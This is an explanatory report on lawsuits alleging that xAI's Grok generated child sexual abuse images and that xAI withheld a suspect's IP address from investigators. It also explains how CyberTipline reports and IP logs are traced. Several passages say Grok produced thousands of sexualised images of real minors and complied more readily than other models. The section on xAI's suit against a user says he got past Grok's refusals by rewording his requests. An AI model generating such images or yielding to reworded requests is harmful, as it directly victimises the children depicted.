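# The allegation that xAI withheld a suspected offender's IP address from investigators

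## The lawsuit, and how a report about abuse images reaches the police

Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit in California allege that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reported a user for suspected child sexual abuse images but left out the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection at a given time. They allege that investigators then asked xAI for the address more than once and got no answer. Both claims are unproven, and the press had reported no ruling on either by early December 2026.

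CSAM, the legal shorthand for child sexual abuse material, means images or videos that sexually exploit a child, including AI-made images of a real child. American companies that learn of CSAM on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports on to the police. How much a missing IP address matters depends on how the people who receive the report would use it.

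### The case

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.*, number 5:26-cv-02246, in the San Jose division of the federal court for the Northern District of California on 16 March 2026. They sued under pseudonyms, two of them through guardians because they were still minors. Martin, Chalos, Sugar and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) sets out 13 counts against X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC. Three rest on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child exploitation crimes sue for damages, and a fourth rests on federal trafficking law. The other nine are state-law claims such as defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

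The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that someone made the images with an app powered by xAI's model, Huo (2026) reported in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. They do not say that anyone typed requests about them into Grok itself. This affects who would hold a useful IP address, because an outside app's operator sees the user's IP address, while the company supplying the model usually sees only those of the operator's servers.

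MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026) dates the amended complaint to 7 July 2026. The amendment added two plaintiffs who allege that Grok was used directly, in which case xAI would ordinarily have seen the user's connection itself. Jane Doe 4, a woman in her twenties in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather made CSAM from a childhood photograph of her. The allegation about the IP address is part of her case. Jane Doe 5, in Wisconsin, alleges that an adult relative of a classmate did the same with a photograph taken when she was 14. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the amendment also added Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant, claiming that the app in the Tennessee case relied on its tools.

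Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms for the plaintiffs, says the amended suit seeks damages, punitive damages and court orders against both companies. The suit proposes two nationwide classes, one for each defendant, of people whose real images as minors were used to make sexually explicit material with Grok or with apps built on Stability AI's models. A judge must certify a class before the named plaintiffs can litigate for its other members.

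AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) is the most recent published account of the docket, and it describes the case as of April 2026. The plaintiffs had filed their complaint and, on the same day, a motion to relate the case to an earlier one so that a single judge might hear both. The court had not yet assigned a judge, and AI Law Wiki knew of no answer or motion to dismiss from xAI. The press has since reported only the July amendment, and no ruling, schedule or trial date. Federal rules ordinarily give a defendant only weeks to respond to an amended complaint, so xAI has probably filed something by now that nobody has written about.

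A chart in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk’s xAI sued again* (2026) lists another proposed class action against xAI, *Doe v. xAI Corp.*, which is easy to confuse with this one. An adult woman filed it in the same district on 23 January 2026 over sexualised deepfakes, and it is before Judge P. Casey Pitts. It may well be the earlier case that the Tennessee plaintiffs had in mind in their motion, though AI Law Wiki does not name that case. It now has four plaintiffs, one of whom also alleges that a family member used Grok on pictures of her as a minor. xAI asked the court to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings and to transfer it to Texas, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes. The judge refused both requests on 28 September 2026, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling decided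 only where and when the suit goes forward, not whether xAI withheld an IP address in Wyoming.

Oregon and Virginia have brought their own cases, accusing the operators of Grok and X of misleading consumers about safeguards (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 23 November 2026). Oregon's suit names companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, a newer name for the xAI business, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July.

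### From a company's filter to a task force

A report starts when a company detects possible CSAM or a request for it. Companies usually find material already in circulation through hash matching, in which software reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of confirmed CSAM. NCMEC shares its own list of more than 12.1 million entries with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But a newly generated image will rarely match anything on a list, so the makers of image generators rely on filters that read the user's request and classifiers that examine the output before the user sees it. The *Class Action Complaint* describes both as industry standard. A request can therefore trigger an alert even if the system refused it and no image exists.

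Once the company is aware of apparent CSAM, federal law requires it to report the material to the CyberTipline, the intake system that NCMEC has run since 1998. A company under this duty is called a "provider". A CyberTipline report is essentially a form with fields for the file, the user's details, the IP address and the time of the incident. The provider's staff fill it in by hand, or its software fills it in automatically. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total.

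Companies vary in how much work they put into filling in the form well. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society, found that many reports were of low quality. Sometimes this was because executives would not spare engineers to connect the form's fields to the company's records, or because the employee who understood the process had left without writing it down. The interviews suggested that a report is more useful to police when it includes information about the offender's location ("particularly an upload IP address"), information about the victim, the file or chat itself, and the time of the incident.

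NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is, because which police force gets the report depends on the user's location. An IP address is the most direct clue. Internet companies hold addresses in blocks, and commercial databases map those blocks to countries, regions and, less reliably, cities. Once NCMEC has identified a plausible state, it can make the report available to the Internet Crimes Against Children task force there, one of a network of regional units that bring together local, state and federal investigators.

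When NCMEC cannot tell which state a US report concerns, it makes the report available to federal law enforcement, and no local force receives it as its own. This was the case for 153,000 of the more than 2 million reports that pointed to the United States in 2025. Across the industry, more than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information to determine where the offence took place. NCMEC sorts reports into "referrals", which usually contain user details, imagery and a possible location, and "informational" reports, which contain too little information or concern viral images that many people have already reported. Police use the looser term "actionable" for a report with enough information to begin finding a suspect or a victim.

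An investigator on the task force has to choose which reports to pursue first, with limited information about which are most urgent. The Stanford researchers give the example of two reports that each document one person uploading one image. Nothing in the reports distinguishes them, but one leads nowhere and the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is currently abusing. Opening the attached file may also require a warrant. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the government must get one before it opens a reported file that nobody at the company had viewed, but other courts have ruled differently.

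The investigator looks up which internet company holds the IP address and serves it with legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order or warrant that compels a company to hand over data. A subpoena is normally enough to get a subscriber's name and address, and an investigator can often get one without going to a judge. The company checks its logs and replies with a name and street address. The investigator then gathers other evidence linking that household to the offence and asks a judge for a warrant to search the home. This requires probable cause, roughly a fair probability that evidence is there. Officers seize phones and computers, which usually provide the best evidence of who did what.

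If the report lacks an IP address, the investigator first has to ask the company that sent it for one, informally or through legal process, and wait for a response.

### What an IP address can and cannot show

An internet company's records can show which customer had an IP address at a given time, but an outsider cannot identify the customer from the address alone. The company temporarily assigns most households an address from its pool and may assign a different one after a router restarts or the lease on the address expires. Another customer can then receive the old address.

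For this reason an address without an exact time is close to useless, and an address with the wrong time is worse, because it can lead police to an innocent household. Time zones are an obvious source of mistakes. Servers commonly keep time in UTC, the world standard, while investigators think in local time, and in much of the United States an evening event falls on the next day's date in UTC. The timestamp could also refer to any of several events. A chatbot company may hold one address from the day the user opened the account, another from the latest login and a third from the request that set off the alert. The Stanford researchers therefore advise companies to explain in the report how they define the incident time.

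Even an exact timestamp can fail to identify a customer when many share one address at the same moment. The older and still very common form of IP address allows only about 4.3 billion combinations, too few for the world's devices, so mobile carriers and some home internet companies put large groups of customers behind a single public address. The carrier's equipment separates their traffic by port number, a second number between 0 and 65,535 that accompanies each connection. If a carrier sets aside the lowest 1,024 ports and hands out the rest in blocks of 1,024, then 63 customers can share one address. If investigators ask who was using that address at 10.14 p.m., the carrier can give them 63 names, or just one if they also have the port number. Web servers, on their default settings, generally record the address and time but not the port, so the company that files the report may never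 have had the number that investigators need. Newer addresses, which use the IPv6 standard, are plentiful enough to avoid most of this sharing.

The logs also expire, because no general federal rule makes internet companies keep a record of which customer held which address. Their own policies range from a few months to a year or more. Investigators can send a letter that obliges a company to preserve records it still has, but they first need to know which company and which address to ask about. The records most at risk when an IP address is missing are therefore held by an internet company that has no reason to expect a request for them. A separate rule governs how long the company that made the report must preserve its contents. That period was 90 days when the Stanford researchers wrote, and they complained that material was often gone by the time police asked for it. Congress has since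 extended the period to a year, but the extension doesn't apply to the internet company's logs.

If these steps produce a name, it is the name of whoever pays the internet bill. The person at the keyboard may be a spouse, a teenage son, a lodger, a guest, or a neighbour who knows the wifi password. If the IP address belongs to a café or a university, even more people could have used it. If the user connected through a VPN, a service that relays traffic through its own machines, the address leads to the VPN company, which may be abroad and may keep no logs. A careful investigator treats the subscriber's name as a reason to look at a household, and then checks who lives there, whose email account matches the username, and who was at home at the time.

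### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, someone in Ohio asks an image generator for illegal material at 10.14 p.m. on 1 March 2026. The company's filter catches the request, and its server logs the IP address 203.0.113.45 (from a block reserved for examples), port 51844 and the time, 03:14:07 UTC on 2 March. The user's internet provider shares addresses among customers, as described above, and deletes its logs after 180 days.

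| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The filter flags the request and the server logs the address, port and time |
| 4 March | The company files a CyberTipline report with all three |
| 16 March | NCMEC places the address in Ohio and refers the report to the task force there |
| 6 April | An investigator opens the report and subpoenas the internet company |
| 20 April | The internet company finds that port 51844 fell in the block from 51,200 to 52,223, which one household held at that moment, and sends the subscriber's name |
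| 30 April | After checks on who lives at the house, a judge signs a search warrant |
| 29 August | The internet company's log entry for 2 March expires |

The investigator in this version had four months to spare. If she had read the timestamp as Ohio time, she would have asked about 3.14 a.m. on 2 March, five hours after the event, when another household might have held the same block of ports.

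If the report omitted the IP address but kept the username and the text of the request, NCMEC could not place the user in Ohio, and the report would join those that federal agencies can see but no local force is responsible for. A federal analyst might pick it up in May and ask the company for the address, and the company might answer on 1 September. The answer would be complete and correct, but three days earlier the internet provider would have deleted the only record connecting the address to a house. With a 90-day retention policy, it would have deleted the record on 31 May.

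A late answer can still help. If the user kept returning to the service, the company will have newer IP addresses from later logins, and the internet provider's logs for those may still exist. They can lead to the same home, but they show where the account was used in August, so the investigator would still have to argue that the same person was using it in March.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

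A report without an IP address may still contain an email address or phone number, and either can be enough to find someone. Both also last longer, since people keep an email account for years while their IP address changes. The same email address can appear in reports from several companies, which lets NCMEC or the police link those reports to one person.

An email address usually adds a round of legal process. The investigator serves a legal demand on the email company, which may hold a name, a recovery phone number and a list of recent logins with their IP addresses. The investigator then asks the internet company, as before, who was using one of those IP addresses. Each round can take weeks. The name on the account may be false, and some sign-in services give websites a relay address that only the service can trace to a real inbox. An email address is also much less useful if the reporting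 company stored whatever the user typed without sending a message to verify it.

A phone number can be quicker, because the carrier may have a billing name and home address on file, so investigators don't need to go to a second company. This may not work for prepaid phones, which people can often buy without giving their real name. NCMEC can still infer a likely country from the number and a likely state from its area code, though Americans may keep their numbers when they move.

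The police can use an email address or phone number to work out whose account it probably was, but neither shows which internet connection the user had at the time of the offence. To persuade a judge that the evidence is in a particular house, they will usually still want an IP address, and the most obvious source is the company that received the request.

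## What the complaint says about the report and the investigators' requests

In Jane Doe 4's case, that company was xAI. The public knows her allegations about the missing IP address mostly from a few news stories and her lawyers' announcement, and these accounts differ on some important points.

### The alleged sequence

The complaint alleges that the stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from a single photograph of Jane Doe 4, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. She was about 11 in the photograph and is now in her twenties. He also traded the images on social media, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*.

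xAI allegedly sent NCMEC one report about him, in February 2026, after he asked Grok for an image of sexual violence against the girl. The plaintiffs say that the only picture in the report was the original photograph, an ordinary family snapshot that is legal to own. They say it contained none of the generated images and no IP address, and that investigators asked xAI for the address more than once without getting a reply. According to Lieff Cabraser, this held up the investigation "for weeks".

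Police still found the suspect. Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*, which draws on the Washington Post's August 2026 story about Jane Doe 4, reports that state and local officers searched his devices. Michigan Public and CyberScoop, citing the complaint, report that he faced child exploitation charges and died by suicide two days later. The complaint describes Jane Doe 4 coming to terms with what he had done while helping her mother through his death.

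*Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI* (Datta, 2026) differs from the other accounts in saying that police took the stepfather into custody but released him without charge because xAI's report contained too little evidence. This is probably wrong. NPR and CyberScoop quote the complaint directly, whereas Datta quotes it through the Daily Mail, and the website that published Datta's story says it could not confirm the facts. Release without charge would also be perhaps the most damaging detail for xAI, so Lieff Cabraser is very unlikely to have left it out of an announcement that accuses xAI of obstruction.

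Jane Doe 4 learned of the images only after the police searched the devices, according to Mullick (2026), in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*. So she did not witness any dealings between the police and xAI, and what she and her lawyers know about them presumably comes from investigators or documents. The investigators were evidently willing to talk to her. Her lawyer Annika Martin told NPR that law enforcement had explained to her that the stepfather used Grok because it responded to his requests more readily than other AI models did. In the complaint, that explanation appears "on information and belief", the standard phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot vouch for first-hand. Reporters have not said whether the allegations about the report and the requests carry the same qualification.

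### Three separate failures

The lawyers allege that xAI sent an incomplete report, ignored requests for the IP address, and ignored a request for the generated images. They present these as a single failure to help, but some of the allegations are better supported than others.

| Allegation | Lieff Cabraser | Michigan Public | CyberScoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report lacked the generated images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
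| The report lacked the IP address | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| xAI did not answer requests for the IP address | Yes, "repeated requests" | Yes, "multiple times" | Yes, no number given |
| xAI did not answer a request for the generated images | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

While a missing IP address makes a suspect harder to locate, missing images can hide the crime itself. Anyone who opened this report would have seen an ordinary picture of a child in a nightshirt. It is unclear whether xAI included the text of the stepfather's request, which would have shown what he wanted. Without that text, an investigator would have had little reason to treat the report as urgent, or even as evidence of a crime.

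The report would also have been one of many. *Child Porn Tips In Wyoming Have Quadrupled Since 2018, DCI says* (McFarland, 2023) reported that the commander of Wyoming's task force told state lawmakers that social media companies had sent 199 tips leading back to the state in 2018. By 2023 the number had quadrupled, to about 15 a week. An investigator who took the photograph seriously might well have looked for an 11-year-old, although the girl in it was by then an adult.

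The images may be missing from the report for an ordinary reason. xAI apparently filed the report about one request. If Grok refused that request, there was no resulting image to attach, and xAI would have found the others only by searching the rest of the account. It is also unclear how many of the 7,000 images existed in February. If the stepfather made most of them later, xAI could not have included them, though the plaintiffs could then fairly ask why he still had access to Grok.

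The missing IP address is harder to explain, because a company's servers ordinarily receive an address with every request. The natural reading of the allegation is that xAI's report contained no IP address at all, but the wording varies. The lawyers' announcement says xAI left out "the IP address where these images were created", while NPR's summary says it left out the alleged perpetrator's IP address, which sounds broader. A chatbot company may hold several addresses for one user, so under the lawyers' narrower wording xAI could have supplied one address but not the one used to create the images. A press release is weak support for such a close reading, though.

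xAI's alleged silence when asked for the IP address is the most serious of the three failures, and all three accounts include it. A company can leave a field blank by accident, but that excuse is much weaker once an investigator writes to point out the gap. Unless the message went to an inbox that nobody watched, someone at xAI knew that the police wanted one particular user's address, and looking that up is a far smaller job than repairing a reporting system.

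Only CyberScoop mentions the request for the generated images. It says the police asked xAI for thousands of images that Grok had made from the photograph, but xAI's report allegedly contained none of them, so it is unclear how the police knew about them. They may have asked for whatever the user had generated, and learned the number later from his devices. Or they may have asked after the search, to complete their evidence, in which case xAI's silence about the images could not have delayed them in finding him. The police generally need a warrant to get a user's files from a company, whereas a subpoena is often enough for an IP address. xAI would therefore have had better grounds for refusing an informal request for the images than one for the IP address, though that is no reason to leave it unanswered.

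### Why the plaintiffs call it obstruction

Lieff Cabraser says that the amended complaint accuses xAI of having "obstructed a law enforcement investigation". Obstruction of justice is a crime that generally requires proof of intent, and nobody has reported a criminal charge against xAI. Obstruction is also not among the civil claims that the firm and the press have listed. The lawyers seem to be using the word to describe how xAI's silence affected the police.

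The plaintiffs' case is strong if the facts are as they allege. xAI had reported this user to NCMEC, so it knew that he was suspected of a serious crime. It had the best record of what he had asked Grok to do and of the connection he had used. Jane Doe 4 said in her lawyers' announcement, "When law enforcement came looking for the perpetrator, xAI went silent." Even a refusal would have been more useful, since a company that demands a warrant at least tells investigators what to do next. For all the investigators knew, the child in the photograph was still 11 and living with the man who had uploaded it. While they waited, he was free to keep making and trading images.

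The lawyers also describe Jane Doe 4's case as part of a pattern, and claim that 90% of xAI's reports were of no practical use to the police. Even if that figure is right, it concerns the content of xAI's reports, not how xAI treated investigators who followed up. So far, the claim that xAI ignored investigators rests on Jane Doe 4's case alone. The published accounts contain no similar allegation about Jane Doe 5, whose alleged abuser the police also arrested.

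Whether "obstructed" is a fair description also depends on how the police asked. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman in April that the company works with police "pursuant to appropriate legal process". If an investigator only sent an email, xAI's silence was unhelpful, and perhaps callous given the subject, but it did not defy a legal demand. If the investigator served a subpoena and xAI ignored it, "obstructed" would be fair. The investigator could then have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. No reporter has mentioned such an attempt, though a few weeks may have been too short a time to make one.

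### How the report could have reached Wyoming

According to Michigan Public, the complaint identifies Wyoming's task force as one of the agencies involved in Jane Doe 4's case. A report with no clue to the user's state would normally have stayed with federal agencies, so something must have pointed investigators to Wyoming.

The simplest possibility is that xAI's report contained another identifier. Fernández wrote that every report xAI submitted in 2026 included the user's name, email address and phone number where available. Wyoming has only one area code, 307, so a local phone number would have let NCMEC guess the state. An email address would have required an extra round of legal process, which would fit a delay of weeks.

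Datta writes that the first tip went to a task force in another state and blames xAI for this, but NCMEC decides where to send a report, using whatever location information it has. If the tip did go to the wrong state, that helps the plaintiffs, because the task force there would have spent time on the case before passing it on, and an accurate IP address might have prevented that. But it would also mean that the report contained some clue to the user's location, such as a phone number he had kept after moving, because otherwise NCMEC would have had no reason to pick that state. The other published accounts do not mention a task force in another state, so the claim needs better support than one second-hand story.

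The police may also have found him through another company's report. He allegedly traded the images on social media, and social media companies have the same duty to report CSAM. The plaintiffs allege that xAI sent only one report about him, which doesn't rule out a report from another company that included an IP address. Or officers may have seized the phone of someone he traded with and found his messages there.

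How much xAI's silence mattered depends on what information the police already had. If another company had given them a usable IP address, they could trace the stepfather without xAI, and its help would have saved them little time. If they had only xAI's report and an email address, they had to use a slower method to find something xAI could have looked up in minutes.

### Missing dates and documents

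No published account of the case identifies the agency that asked xAI for the IP address, or gives the number or dates of the requests. It is also unclear whether an officer sent an email, filled in a web form or served a subpoena.

The complaint is almost as vague about the length of the delay. xAI filed its report in February and the plaintiffs filed their amended complaint on 7 July, after the stepfather's death, so the delay lasted 22 weeks at most. An internet provider that keeps its logs for six months could still have matched an IP address from February to a household, but one that keeps them for 90 days might not have been able to.

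Some of this vagueness is deliberate. *Incident 1643* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, omits a more specific chronology because it could make the victim easier to identify. Jane Doe 4's lawyers have the same reason to keep dates out of a press release, so the lack of dates is not a sign that the allegation is weak. It's harder to see why the lawyers would not say whether the police used legal process, since that would identify nobody and, if the police did use it, would make the plaintiff's case much stronger.

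Three organisations could answer most of these questions. NCMEC should be able to see whether the IP address field in xAI's report was blank, but it declined to comment to NPR and referred NPR to law enforcement. The Wyoming Division of Criminal Investigation, which runs the state's task force, should know what its officers asked for and when, but it did not respond to NPR. xAI should have copies of the report and of any requests it received, but it did not respond to NPR or CyberScoop. Public agencies often decline to discuss cases that involve a victim of sexual abuse, so readers can't infer much from the lack of comment by NCMEC and the Wyoming investigators.

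The most useful single document might be the application for a search warrant, if the police needed one to search the stepfather's devices. An officer applying for a warrant must explain to a judge, under oath, why the evidence points to a particular person or place. In a case like this, the officer usually describes the original tip, the records the police requested from companies, and the replies. The published accounts cite no warrant application or other Wyoming court record, and because the stepfather is dead, no criminal trial will make the evidence public. The plaintiffs' lawyers can still try to obtain the records for the federal lawsuit, probably under seal, because the records would name the stepfather and make Jane Doe 4 easy to identify.

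## What xAI says about its reports and its work with police

xAI has given no public answer to Jane Doe 4's allegation about the IP address. It did not respond to NPR or CyberScoop in July 2026. Engadget also asked for comment, after the Washington Post had told her story, and promised to add any reply to its article, which contains none. No reporter has described an answer or a motion to dismiss that deals with the allegation.

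This silence is weak evidence of anything, because companies facing a lawsuit often say nothing outside court. The Spokesman-Review's *Teens allege Musk’s Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors* reports that xAI also gave no immediate reply in March when reporters asked about the original Tennessee complaint. Readers have to piece together xAI's side from what the company has written for other purposes, mainly a letter to a senator, its rules for police requests and its lawsuits against users.

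xAI's filings in the separate deepfake class action from January are less help, because the arguments reported so far are about procedure. KQED reports that xAI wanted that case moved to Texas partly because three plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice about X's terms of service, which send disputes to courts there. It also wanted a pause while related criminal proceedings went on. Neither argument fits Jane Doe 4 well. The published accounts do not say that she ever had an account with X or xAI, and her stepfather's death rules out any prosecution of him. xAI might still ask for a pause because of the charges against the man in Jane Doe 5's case.

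### The letter to Senator Grassley

xAI's fullest account of its reporting is the letter that Fernández sent on 22 April 2026 to Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. It was a reply to a letter of 8 April. Grassley had asked xAI, probably in that same letter, what it had changed after hearing from NCMEC and what it had done to improve the location information in its reports.

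Fernández wrote that NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked details the police could use. xAI arranged a live meeting to discuss the problem. By 10 January 2026 it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more complete information and rebuilt its reporting software so that every report in 2026 would contain the fuller data. xAI sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and had already sent more than 127,000 in 2026, at about three times the previous year's daily rate.

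This is a reasonably good answer to the charge that xAI did not care whether its reports were useful. Resubmitting old reports is tedious, and a company that only wanted to look better in future could have skipped it. Fernández also had reason to be careful with his facts, since knowingly misleading a congressional committee can be a crime. But he wrote 11 weeks before the amended complaint and was not responding to Jane Doe 4. He also concedes in his letter that the reports had been missing useful details until NCMEC complained.

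He is least clear about IP addresses. After describing the names, email addresses and phone numbers in the 2026 reports, he adds that xAI "has also enhanced its reports to include IP addresses and session data" (records of a user's visits) so that others can work out where the user is, but he doesn't say when. If xAI made this change by January, its February report on Jane Doe 4's stepfather should have included an IP address, so either the letter or the plaintiffs' allegation is wrong about that report. Both could be true if xAI made the change in March or April.

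Grassley had asked for records of the changes, which might have established the date. Fernández mentions no enclosed records, so the public has only his summary.

He also wrote that xAI preserves the data for 12 months. If that covers the stepfather's connection records, xAI should still have had them when investigators asked, and should have them now, so it could not easily claim that they had expired, as an internet provider might. Fernández gave no figures for how many police requests xAI gets or how long it takes to answer them, which would have been more relevant to Jane Doe 4's case than the number of reports.

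### What "appropriate legal process" could mean

Fernández said that xAI works with police "pursuant to appropriate legal process". That condition may be the company's best defence on the published facts. xAI could argue that it explains the unanswered requests, but has not done so.

xAI now publishes its rules for police under the name SpaceXSI. The rules allow xAI to release non-public information about a user only when a subpoena, court order, warrant or similar legal process requires it. A request must be addressed to the right company, be on official letterhead or in a form set by law, and be signed by someone with the power to issue compulsory orders. It must also identify the user and explain exactly what the police want and why. xAI refuses to process vague or overly broad requests, and warns agencies that they will wait longer if they do not use its online portal.

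These rules were in force in late November 2026, but the central condition is older. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), which is based on a lecture given on 31 March, quotes it. The condition was probably also in force in February.

If an investigator emailed xAI to ask for the missing IP address, the email would have failed several of these tests. It would not have been a subpoena, and a detective cannot usually compel a company to hand over data just by signing a letter. The investigator could also easily have written to X instead of xAI, because Grok is built into X, which has its own rules and contact for police requests. xAI could then say that it never received a valid request, or that it received a request from someone who had no right to an answer.

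A company has good reasons to insist on formal process. Criminals have posed as police officers to obtain people's data, and an email is easier to fake than a subpoena served through official channels. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies should go further and demand a warrant before handing over what users type, because a chatbot's logs can be a comprehensive record of someone's life. An IP address reveals much less, but other companies also require formal process for it. OpenAI (2025) requires at least a subpoena or its equivalent for user information other than content. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* set a similar condition for non-public account information.

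Some evidence also suggests that xAI cooperates with valid legal requests. Pfefferkorn describes a case in which the FBI served a warrant on xAI and obtained a suspect's Grok prompts. The warrant is sealed, so it's unclear how quickly xAI responded, and one case isn't enough to establish how xAI handles ordinary requests from state task forces.

The defence could explain why xAI refused an informal request, but not why it sent no reply. A standard message with a link to the portal would have protected the user's privacy just as well.

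The condition also doesn't explain why the address was missing from the report. xAI sends CyberTipline reports without waiting for a subpoena, and Fernández wrote that those reports now include IP addresses. The company evidently doesn't think its privacy rules prevent it from including them.

xAI's published rules contain no procedure for emergencies. Both OpenAI and X say that they may release data without the usual process in an emergency. An investigator who believed that an 11-year-old was living with the suspect might well have wanted to use such a procedure. xAI may handle emergencies anyway without publishing a procedure. Pfefferkorn also calls the company's rule ambiguous. OpenAI specifies that it releases content only for a warrant or its equivalent, whereas xAI lists a subpoena, court order and warrant together without saying which data each can be used to obtain.

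All of this assumes that the requests were informal. If investigators served a valid subpoena, xAI's silence would also break the promise in its own rules to disclose whatever it can reasonably retrieve.

### xAI's lawsuits against its users

On 14 July 2026, a week after the amended complaint, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, and had Grok turn them into sexual images. An Internet Crimes Against Children task force had already been involved in his arrest, and he faces eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor.

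xAI's position is that Harwood is responsible for what he made. Its terms ban users from undressing real people in images and from sexualising children. The company says that Grok refused his requests on "numerous occasions" and that he kept rewording them until he got around its safeguards. Quartz (2026) quotes xAI's description of this as "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends". xAI wants damages, a declaration that he broke its terms and a permanent order keeping him off Grok. It also wants him to pay its costs if his victims sue the company.

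This argument has some merit. No filter stops every request, and a man who rewrites a request after several refusals knows that the company forbids it. xAI has since made the same argument against a photographer in Arkansas. Police arrested him in June, and he faces more than 200 charges, according to OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026). *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (Schonauer, 2026) reports that he allegedly used pictures of his clients' children, and that xAI again says the user is responsible for the result.

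Critics reply that xAI built and promoted the feature it is now suing people for using. In Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Mike Masnick points out that Elon Musk publicly joined the craze for asking Grok to put people in bikinis by requesting such a picture of himself. Masnick suspects that xAI sued Harwood to get ahead of a story that was getting worse. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) recounts that xAI gave Grok a "spicy mode" in August 2025 that could produce photorealistic nudity, and later let users edit images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI is also a defendant in several courts, including the High Court in London, over whether the developer is responsible for what its users make.

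xAI's own account of Harwood also raises an awkward question. He allegedly misused Grok for ten weeks, and if it refused him many times in that period, the company had many chances to notice him. The coverage of the suit doesn't say when xAI suspended his accounts or whether it reported him to NCMEC. The dates also overlap with Musk's statement in January, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That may have been true of what Musk knew, but his company now alleges that at least one user was making such images at around that time.

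The demand for legal costs is unlikely to bring in much money, since few individuals could pay for a large company's defence in court. It may be more useful as a warning to other users. xAI would also find it hard to make the same demand in Jane Doe 4's case, because it could claim only against a dead man's estate and would risk taking money from the family of the woman suing the company.

Blaming the user does not answer the allegation about the IP address. Jane Doe 4's stepfather may be fully to blame for asking Grok for the images, but he did not control what xAI put in its report or whether the company replied to the police.

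### Do xAI's figures add up?

xAI makes its most specific claim about results in its complaint against Harwood. It said it had sent NCMEC 73,604 reports so far in 2026 and suspended 52,222 accounts, which led to at least 244 arrests. Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, and Techdirt both quote the sentence.

The report count is very hard to reconcile with the letter to Grassley. A running total for the year should only go up, but xAI's total fell by more than 53,000 between April and July.

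| Where xAI gave the figure | Period | Reports to NCMEC | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Grassley | All of 2025 | Over 135,000 | About 370 |
| Letter to Grassley | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 | About 1,130 |
| Complaint against Harwood | 1 January to 14 July 2026 | 73,604 | About 380 |

If xAI had kept up the pace in the letter, it would have sent about 220,000 reports by the day it sued Harwood. Its lawyers may have used an old figure, since at the letter's average pace xAI would have passed 73,604 reports in early March. The letter may also include the reports that xAI resubmitted in early January, while the complaint leaves them out. But if xAI resubmitted one report for each of the 28,255 users, that would explain only about half of the gap. The two documents might also cover different parts of Musk's business, or one of them might be wrong. xAI does not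 seem to have explained the difference publicly.

The mismatch makes xAI's totals a poor basis for judging its reporting until the company explains how it counts. It does not show that xAI misled anyone, and neither number shows whether a particular report contained an IP address.

Suspending an account doesn't stop its user from opening another, and Harwood allegedly had two accounts. It's also unclear how many of the 52,222 suspensions related to children, because the complaint mentions them in a passage about violations of xAI's rules in general.

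### Arrests that followed reports

If the number is right, the 244 arrests are the best evidence in xAI's favour, because they would mean that police have repeatedly managed to use its reports. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports in the complaint's count. The rate may not be as low as it sounds, since several reports can concern one person, some users live abroad, and an investigation can take months. The quoted passage doesn't explain how xAI learned of the arrests or determined that its reports had led to them.

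In Pennsylvania, for example, X sent NCMEC automated reports about 37 images that a Bucks County man had allegedly uploaded or shared through Grok in April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Local investigators took up the case in May and traced email and IP addresses to his home. They searched it and arrested him on 5 June, and he appeared in court four days later.

The comparison with Wyoming is imperfect. The reports came from X, which belongs to the same group as xAI but may use a different reporting system. It is also unclear whether the reports contained the IP addresses or investigators had to obtain them afterwards. The man allegedly used Grok in April, and by the end of that month Fernández had told Grassley that xAI's own reports included IP addresses. The case is a good sign for Grok reports from the spring onwards, but it is weak evidence about a report that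 xAI filed in February.

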